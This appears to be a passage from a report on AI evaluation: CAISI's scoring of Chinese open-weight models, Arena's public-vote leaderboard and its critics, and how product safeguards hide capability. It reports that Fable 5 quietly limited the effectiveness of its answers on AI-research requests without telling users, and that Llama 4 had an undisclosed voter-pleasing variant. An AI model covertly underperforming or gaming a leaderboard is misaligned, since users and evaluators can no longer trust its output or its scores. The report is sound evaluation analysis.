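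GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would have odds of 12.5 to 1 and solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 58% of the time. The tripling is slightly rounded; CAISI's later reports equate 400 points with ten times the odds, which would make the factor about 14 but leave the 93% unchanged.

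The difference between two benchmark scores usually looks smaller than this, because many tasks are too easy or too hard to separate the models. For example, both models might always solve a third of the tasks and never solve another third. If V4 Pro solves the remaining tasks half the time and GPT-5.5 solves them 93% of the time, their scores are 50% and 64%, and the odds of those scores differ by a factor of only 1.8.

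### How a two-month lag became eight

CAISI reported how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models, measured as the time since they reached the same level. The lag was about eight months on CAISI's benchmarks, where V4 Pro matched GPT-5, and about two months on DeepSeek's benchmarks, where it matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Disagreement over particular scores explains little of this difference. Only two of CAISI's nine benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, appear in DeepSeek's report. The GPQA-Diamond scores match, but V4 Pro's SWE-bench Verified score is about 7 points lower in CAISI's test. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps per task.

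Most of the extra lag comes from three benchmarks that DeepSeek didn't report. V4 Pro was 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive, 16 behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, it was 0.7 points ahead.

One possible reason is that DeepSeek left out the kinds of task its model was worst at. Its table contains no hacking tests or abstract puzzles. But the table does include unflattering results, since V4 Pro did worse than Opus 4.6 on 13 of the 21 benchmarks with scores for both. Another possible reason is that the model had learned the style of well-known public tests, or even their answers. That fits its results on PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set, but not on CTF-Archive, which is public. V4 Pro also did well on four tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported: FrontierScience and three mathematics contests.

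DeepSeek's own report puts V4 Pro about three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that this is broadly consistent with other estimates of a seven-month American lead. The developer's and government's estimates are therefore closer than "two months against eight" suggests.

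Benchmarks in the same report can give opposite impressions of a model. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later small model scored 74.2% on the programming test DeepSWE, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5. That result alone would suggest that DeepSeek had caught up, but the same model scored 36.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, almost 20 points below the best score in the table.

### Objections to the eight months

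Outsiders can't inspect the PortBench tasks or the ARC-AGI-2 questions behind two of V4 Pro's three worst results, so they can't tell, for example, whether some PortBench tasks have faulty tests or favour models trained on a particular scaffold. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for individual questions. Statisticians could then check whether a benchmark measures one coherent ability or partly reflects formatting and contamination. Publishing the PortBench tasks would make the benchmark useless as a held-out test, but CAISI could release anonymous results for each task without revealing the tasks. CAISI has promised a detailed description of the benchmark.

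The result also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI weights the five domains equally, then splits each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Of the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive each count for 20% and PortBench for 10%, so the three tests V4 Pro did worst on account for half the weight. V4 Pro is on average 7.7 points behind Opus 4.6 with these weights, but would be 4.8 points behind if all nine benchmarks counted equally. Weighting the domains equally is reasonable, since otherwise the three similar mathematics contests would count for a third of the result, but other reasonable choices would give a different lag.

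The lag also averages over different abilities. The website Live in the Future suggests that the gap could be weeks in mathematics and more than a year in hacking. The mathematics estimate fits CAISI's table, in which V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests. A statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability score can't represent this pattern, because it assumes that an AI model that is better at one kind of task is better at all of them. The website also points out that CAISI didn't test images, languages other than English or very long documents, although V4 Pro can read a million tokens at once.

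Item response theory may also work less well for AI models than for students. An exam may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, while CAISI had 35 models and far more questions than models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines how this imbalance and the tendency of models' abilities to cluster affect reliability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made rankings unstable. CAISI reports V4 Pro's score as 800 ± 28 points, but that margin does not cover how much the score might change with different benchmarks.

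Finally, CAISI has a stake in the result. Its best defense against a charge of bias is that it fixed the list of tests in advance, but such a list could still favor some models. None of the three decisive tests was among the eight that CAISI used for Kimi K2 Thinking five months earlier. CAISI had a good reason to add harder tests, since leading models were already scoring around 90% on several of the old ones. But it may have had some idea of which tasks Chinese models do poorly on.

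Other parts of the evaluation make deliberate bias less likely. CAISI published its formula, gave all models the same scaffold and budgets, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and confirmed one of DeepSeek's scores. It also reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. The eight-month estimate is therefore credible for CAISI's mix of tasks, but a different mix could easily move it by several months.

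### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, used much the same method. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using any Z.ai API. It chose an 8-bit copy over the 16-bit original because Z.ai appears to serve the 8-bit version to its own customers. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, on GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, to check that the compression had not seriously reduced the model's performance. It tested the American models through APIs with some safeguards switched off.

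GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. V4 Pro's lag was eight months, but the difference doesn't show that the lag had shrunk, because the new benchmarks left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on the seven benchmarks that were run in full on both.

Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 also looked more accurate on familiar tests. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured scores of 41.7% for GLM-5.2, 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

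The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 must have used a hosted copy, because the institutes published it before Moonshot had released the weights. CAISI doesn't say who hosted the model or on what terms. Krywko reports that demand for Moonshot's service exceeded its computing capacity at the time, so the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on Chrome's code engine. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

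CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than its other estimates because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Another reason for caution is that the joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had measured 21.4% two weeks earlier, and the difference is not explained. It is small compared with the gap to the American models, but it is about a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights, so others can now repeat the test on their own machines.

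### How far open-weight models trail

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute didn't use the Chinese developers' own services for these tests, but it doesn't say whether it ran the weights itself or used another provider.

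The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at the simulated network attack, with up to 100 million. These are its results next to the other estimates:

| Source | Model | Tasks | Comparable closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's figures | V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
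| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Reasoning | None named as equal | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

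The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, but the range of four to seven months leaves out V4 Pro's poor result in the simulated network attack. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was released. UK AISI also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

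Few other organisations could confirm these estimates with a common measure. METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of progress, but Costa's sample of 62 AI systems has no METR time horizon for any of its 35 open-weight models.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, level with GPT-5 from August 2025. Opus 4.6 reached 999 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in April. American models therefore gained about 200 points in the first six months and another 260 in the next two. Even if open-weight models stay eight months behind, the gap in ability will widen whenever closed models improve faster than usual.

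The most recent British result suggests that open-weight models have since made a similar jump in hacking. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks, and that the lag had "broadly held". Kimi's weights had been public since November, but the institute ran the model through an API, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

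## Ranking models by votes from the public

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer, so Arena lets the person who asked judge the responses. The site opened in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers. As of 22 November 2026, its main leaderboard, which covers text conversations, ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

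### From votes to scores

On Arena, a visitor compares two anonymous models' answers to their prompt, can ask follow-up questions, and votes for one model or calls a tie. The site then names the models and picks new ones for the next comparison, as *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. Votes cast after the names appear don't count.

Averaging each model's wins would flatter models that had met weak opponents. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating players from the results of paired contests. Each model has a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B is

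P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the formula CAISI uses to rate models on tasks, with a rival model in place of the task. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of 20 points, the exponent is −20/400 = −0.05, and 10^(−0.05) is 0.89, so the chance of winning is 1/1.89, or about 53%. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance.

Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A wins 60% of its battles with model B, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B also wins 60% of its battles with model C, A should be about 140 points above C and beat it 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without matching every pair.

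A tie counts as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*). This pulls the scores closer together. Arena also publishes a version of the leaderboard without ties, which has about a quarter fewer votes for the leading models. In that version, first and tenth place are 36 points apart, compared with 29 when ties count.

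### How close the leading models are

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives the following figures for 22 November. The last two columns come from a separate Arena leaderboard for front-end coding (building web pages and apps), which uses its own scale.

| Model | Text rank | Text score | Text votes | Coding rank | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | 4 | 1769 ± 15 |
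| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | Below 10 | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 6 | 1765 ± 14 |
| Muse Wonder | 4 | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | Below 10 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 2 | 1819 ± 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 | Below 10 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 1 | 1824 ± 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 | Below 10 | – |

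With a lead of 7 points over Argon, Carbon should win 51% of their battles, counting a tie as half a win. It leads the model in 15th place by 34 points and should win 55% of battles against it. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, Carbon should win only 78%.

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and many overlap, so Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Opus 5.5's interval runs from 1500 to 1512, and only Carbon's and Argon's intervals lie wholly above it, so its best possible rank is third. By the same reasoning, Carbon could be as low as third.

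### What a vote measures

A vote records which answer the voter preferred. The voter may not know whether either answer is correct, since people often ask about things they don't understand. Voters also choose the prompts, and few are very difficult. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, about a third of prompts met its standard for "hard" in November 2025, and 5.5% met its standard for "expert".

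Rankings based on public votes can differ a lot from those based on task benchmarks. In CAISI's April 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all nine benchmarks. On Arena's text leaderboard, Opus 4.6 is eighth, and no OpenAI model, including GPT-5.5, is in the top 15. GPT-5 is 113th, below a March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

Rankings also differ between Arena's leaderboards. Carbon should win 53% of text battles against Fable 5.2 but only 42% of battles over front-end code. On text, Fable 5.2 is level with Opus 4.6, a model nine months older. One likely reason is that both answer everyday questions well enough that voters mostly judge their manner. A buyer who needs a coding agent would learn little from the text ranking, but someone choosing a chatbot for general use may care about the same things as these voters.

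Factors unrelated to the content of an answer also affect how people vote. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles, and found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects along with the scores and corrects for them.

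Arena uses the same approach to correct for style. For length, for example, it would add a term to the formula for the difference in length between the two answers, and fit the size of the effect to the votes. Suppose the fitted effect is 10 points for every 100 extra words. A model whose answers are 200 words longer than its rival's then gets a 20-point advantage from length. If it wins 53% of their battles, Arena would attribute the whole advantage to length and give the two models the same score. Longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, so the correction can go too far. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction by default on its web search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

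### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

A model tuned to please voters gave the clearest sign that style can win votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" that the public could not download.

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In them, the model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard Maverick ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, The Decoder adds. Nobody published a test that changed only the formatting, so some of the drop may reflect differences other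 than style.

Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In November 2026 the released Maverick ranked 260th.

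### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The experimental Maverick was one of the versions Meta had tried. Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before the release, and another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. They studied data from 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They disclosed that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on Arena.

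"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified private variants using about 5,800 battles collected from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. It relied on the models' replies about their own identity, which Cai and colleagues found usually name the right developer. Google had ten private variants in those months, and academic laboratories had none.

Private testing lets a developer publish only its best result. Even if all 27 variants are equally good, some will score higher than others by chance. If each score has the same standard error, the highest of 27 will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. The highest of 10 will be about 1.5 above it and the highest of 50 about 2.25.

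The margins on the current leaderboard can be used to estimate how many points the best of several variants gains from luck. A margin of ±10 points at about 4,300 votes implies a standard error of about 5 points. The standard error would be about 6 points at 3,000 votes and between 10 and 11 at 1,000. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore gain about 12 points from luck with 3,000 votes each, or about 21 points with 1,000 each.

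Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

#### Unequal shares of the data

Developers also get data from battles, because a developer that runs its own API receives every prompt Arena sends to its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, whose developers had published more than the weights, received 8.9%.

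Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On the busiest days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the small developer Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. Developers also get more data from private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To test whether this data is valuable, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

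| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by a relative 112%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. The Arena data had made the model better at Arena-like prompts without making it more knowledgeable. Of the prompts in the researchers' sample from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

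#### Retired models

Arena had also stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it had officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of closed models and about 88% of open ones.

Retiring a model can distort the scores of those that remain, because visitors' prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues gave model B a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind and a 20% chance on the second. Most battles involved the first kind at the beginning and the second kind later. When D was retired halfway through, B kept its wins from the first half and was not compared with D in the second, when most battles were of the kind D was better at. As a result, B ranked too high and D too low. The formula, like CAISI's, gives each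 model only one score, so it can't correct for this.

### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed most of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It was right on some points, but on others its reply addressed the findings less fully than it seemed to.

Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from private testing. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores at random from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, so the result depended entirely on that width. Arena ran its own simulation, based on real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

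Arena's estimate of how much a developer can gain from luck is much more accurate than the paper's. Today's margins of error imply that picking the top scorer among 50 equally good variants would add about 14 points, close to Arena's figure. A later version of the paper simulates individual battles, but it still reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Gains that large are possible only if some variants really are better than others, and Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

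But on a leaderboard this crowded, an 11-point gain would lift the model now in tenth place to about fourth, even though it would raise a model's win rate against an equally rated model from 50% to only 51.6%. A variant that really is better at winning votes also may not be better at anything else, as the experimental Maverick showed.

Arena replied that the bias disappears as people vote on the model after its release. This is correct if the developer releases the variant it tested. Suppose a model starts with 3,000 votes and a score that is 12 points too high by luck. After 3,000 new votes, the bias falls to 6 points, and after 27,000 it falls to about one. But most of the publicity comes in the first days, when the bias is largest. New votes also don't remove an advantage that comes from style, because new voters may like the same style.

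Arena said that the difference between the two identical Cohere models' scores was normal statistical noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. Arena is right, since the 17-point difference is about one standard error. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer exploits normal noise when it publishes only its highest score. The 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model is just over two standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation for it.

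Private testing on Arena seems to have been open to every developer, but not everyone knew about it. Responding to the charge that it had a secret policy for favoured companies, Arena pointed out that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting. It said it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, including image models. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* does cover unreleased models, so private testing was not secret. But Arena also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old one had not. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only after asking Arena about something else in late 2024.

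Arena added that it had always published results only for publicly available models. Meta's experimental Maverick was an exception, whatever Arena had intended.

**Open models' share of the data.** Arena criticized the researchers for reporting that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure leaves out models for which only the weights are open. Including them brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The other 119 models shared the remaining 61.4%, about 1.7 times as much per model as the 124 open ones.

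Arena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often. This keeps unequal sampling from biasing the scores, but it doesn't give smaller developers any more data.

Arena said that the training experiment's 112% gain on ArenaHard is not evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge. Nobody has shown a gain of this size on Arena itself, but the result is still relevant because ArenaHard's rankings have a correlation of 98.6% with Arena's, and developers use it to predict how their models will do there. Arena also says that nobody can prepare for its prompts because about 70% of them are new each month, but a model can still learn what kinds of question Arena's visitors ask and what kinds of answer they like. The experiment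 makes it plausible that this gives a model an advantage on Arena, but doesn't measure that advantage.

Singh and colleagues kept their main conclusions about private testing, data access and retired models when they presented their work in late 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### Arena's rules now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts some of the critics' five recommendations:

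| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result | The developer gets the results privately and can withdraw a variant during the test |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | Arena may retire any model, for example when a newer version exists or others are cheaper and better |
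| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

A developer can therefore still try many variants and release the one with the highest score. Arena marks that score as "preliminary" until the model has collected "enough" new votes after its release. Arena had proposed a more precise rule in its 2025 reply, requiring 2,000 new votes for any model chosen from more than ten variants. It also still shares conversations from private tests with the developers.

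Arena's rules against a repeat of the Llama 4 case are stricter. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and must release it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also let developers choose a system prompt for a public model, which could change the model's style. The current version does not mention this.

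### How few votes can change the top rank

Huang and colleagues tested whether removing a few votes would change the ranking. Checking every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores. On data from Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes, equivalent to one or two in a set of 50,000, was enough to change which model came first.

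This is a worst case, because the researchers picked the votes that mattered most. Losing the same number at random would rarely change anything. The result also depends on how close the leaders are. For example, Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon would disappear if about 40 of Carbon's wins had been losses. That is 1% of Carbon's votes but only about 0.0005% of all the votes on the leaderboard. The two models are already tied under Arena's published ranges, so the finding mainly undermines headlines about which model is "number one". Rankings based on an AI judge were not consistently more stable. MT-bench, a smaller test with expert voters and carefully written prompts, was much more robust.

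Deliberate rigging is a more serious concern. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that a few hundred planted votes can change the top rankings. Arena's main protection is that voters don't know which models they are judging, but other studies found that an attacker can often recognise a model from its answers and then vote for or against it every time. Careless voters can also distort the rankings.

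Arena has added several defences since July 2025. It discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which make up less than 4% of votes. It limits how often a very common prompt can count, which removes about 10%. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. These filters make crude attacks harder, but an attacker who votes like everyone else in most battles could still get past them. Arena's changelog includes no estimate of how many planted votes remain. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the ranking code public, so outsiders can recalculate scores from the votes Arena shares, but they can't tell from the code whether those votes were honest.

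## What product safeguards and access rules hide

Anyone who tests a model through a public API is testing a product, which may do less than the underlying model because the developer has blocked some uses. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access. An outsider who tests Fable 5.2's hacking skills will therefore learn little about what the model could do for a Mythos 5.2 customer.

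### How a product withholds an answer

Developers train models to refuse some requests. This kind of refusal comes from the weights, so it remains when the developer switches off every filter around the model.

Filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, are separate systems that monitor the conversation and can stop the model from answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the hacking filter. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe sends anything that looks related to hacking to a second AI model, which decides whether to block the conversation, partly based on the probe's result.

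A blocked request can go to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 5 currently answers the biology and chemistry requests that Fable's filters catch, along with a narrow set of requests about building advanced AI models. Opus 4.8 answers the offensive hacking requests. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, but API customers have to turn the fallback on.

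Finally, account checks decide who can use the version with looser safeguards.

| Safeguard | What the evaluator sees | What Anthropic's API discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines | A stop reason of "refusal" |
| Filter | An empty reply, or one that breaks off | The same stop reason, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" |
| Fallback | A complete answer from a weaker model | The name of the model that answered and a record of each attempt |
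| Account check | Fable's answers, unless the customer has approval for Mythos | Which of the two versions answered |

An evaluator can still miss these signals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a normal, successful response, so a harness that checks only for error messages will mark it as a wrong answer. Anthropic also warns that when requests are sent in bulk, refusals appear among the "succeeded" results. Epoch AI retries requests that fail because of provider faults, but sending a refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal.

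Fallbacks are harder to track in long agent tasks. After one step triggers a fallback, the API can send later steps in the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those steps don't carry the usual marker of a switch, although the response still names the model that answered. If the filter triggers a fallback partway through a streamed reply, the start of the reply names Fable and only the later part names the other model. A harness that reads the name only at the start will attribute the whole reply to Fable.

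The filters also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent working on a harmless task can trigger a block by opening a web page that contains material the filters flag.

A model may also give a weak or incomplete answer instead of refusing, and no stop reason distinguishes this from a lack of ability. Anthropic briefly did this on purpose with Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. The system card stated that the model would identify requests about developing advanced AI and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user, as Willison (2026) recounts. Outsiders knew about the hidden limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it there. An evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have published a low score without knowing that the product had lowered it. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and switched to visible fallbacks, a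 change that the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records on 11 June, two days after the launch.

### The same model with safeguards on and off

Anthropic's own tests show how much capability the safeguards can hide. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to turn a set of crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that with safeguards off, the model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98.0%). Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% and Opus 5, a weaker model, in 52.4%. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, Mythos 5.1 gained full control in 222 of 410 attempts.

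Anthropic published no hacking scores for Fable 5.1, which has identical weights. Its filters blocked every hacking test in the card and Opus 4.8 answered instead, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. With this fallback off, a customer would get almost no answers to such tests. When Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Fable 5 at the June launch, it left blocked requests unanswered, and the model made no progress.

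One set of weights can therefore produce three very different hacking scores, all of which can be correct: near zero with blocking, Opus 4.8's score with fallback, and Mythos's score with safeguards off. A chart that shows Fable's public score next to another company's score with safeguards off doesn't compare the models. For this reason, Anthropic cautions that its own ExploitBench figures may not be comparable with public leaderboards. The American and British institutes avoided the problem in their test of Kimi K3 by having safeguards disabled on the closed models.

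Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should score the same outside the blocked subjects. Anthropic said in June that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. An independent score for Fable 5 on ordinary programming or mathematics is therefore a reasonable measure of the underlying model.

Biology is harder to summarise in one number. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a trial from the newest system card in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. They also found persistent lapses of judgment, such as overestimating how new an idea was. A Fable customer can't repeat the biological part of this trial, because the filters catch a large share of the requests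 it would require. For now, public evidence of the model's abilities in biology comes mainly from Anthropic and testers it has approved.

Even Mythos may understate the model's ability, because it still refuses some malicious requests. Developers therefore also keep a "helpful-only" version, with no safeguards, to measure the most a model could do. Anthropic used one to test how well Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion.

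### Scoring a blocked answer

Suppose an evaluator asks a product 200 questions. It answers 120 correctly and 50 wrongly, and a filter blocks the other 30. The evaluator can calculate several scores from the same run:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked answers count as wrong | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Only answered questions count | 120 / 170 | 71% |
| Every blocked answer would have been right | (120 + 30) / 200 | 75% |
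| A fallback model answers the blocked questions and gets 18 right | (120 + 18) / 200 | 69% |

A buyer whose software stops working whenever the filter blocks a request should use the 60% figure. If the buyer plans to turn on fallback, 69% is the better guide, but the evaluator should label it as the result for a pair of models.

The 71% is useful for comparing models on questions that all of them answered. It is usually a poor estimate of the model's ability on the whole test, because filters block particular subjects and the blocked questions therefore differ from the rest. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions are about biology and all 30 blocked questions are among them. If the model gets 8 of the remaining 10 right, its score on answered biology questions is 80%, but that figure is based on only ten questions, all of which the filter did not flag as unsafe.

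Someone who wants to know what the underlying model can do should report the whole range. With safeguards off, it would get between 120 and 150 of these questions right, or 60% to 75%. In biology, the filtered subject, it would get between 8 and 38 out of 40, or 20% to 95%. The range for the whole test is fairly narrow, but the biology score could be almost anything. A government worried about misuse can't rule out the top of the range, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that the bottom is the best current models can do.

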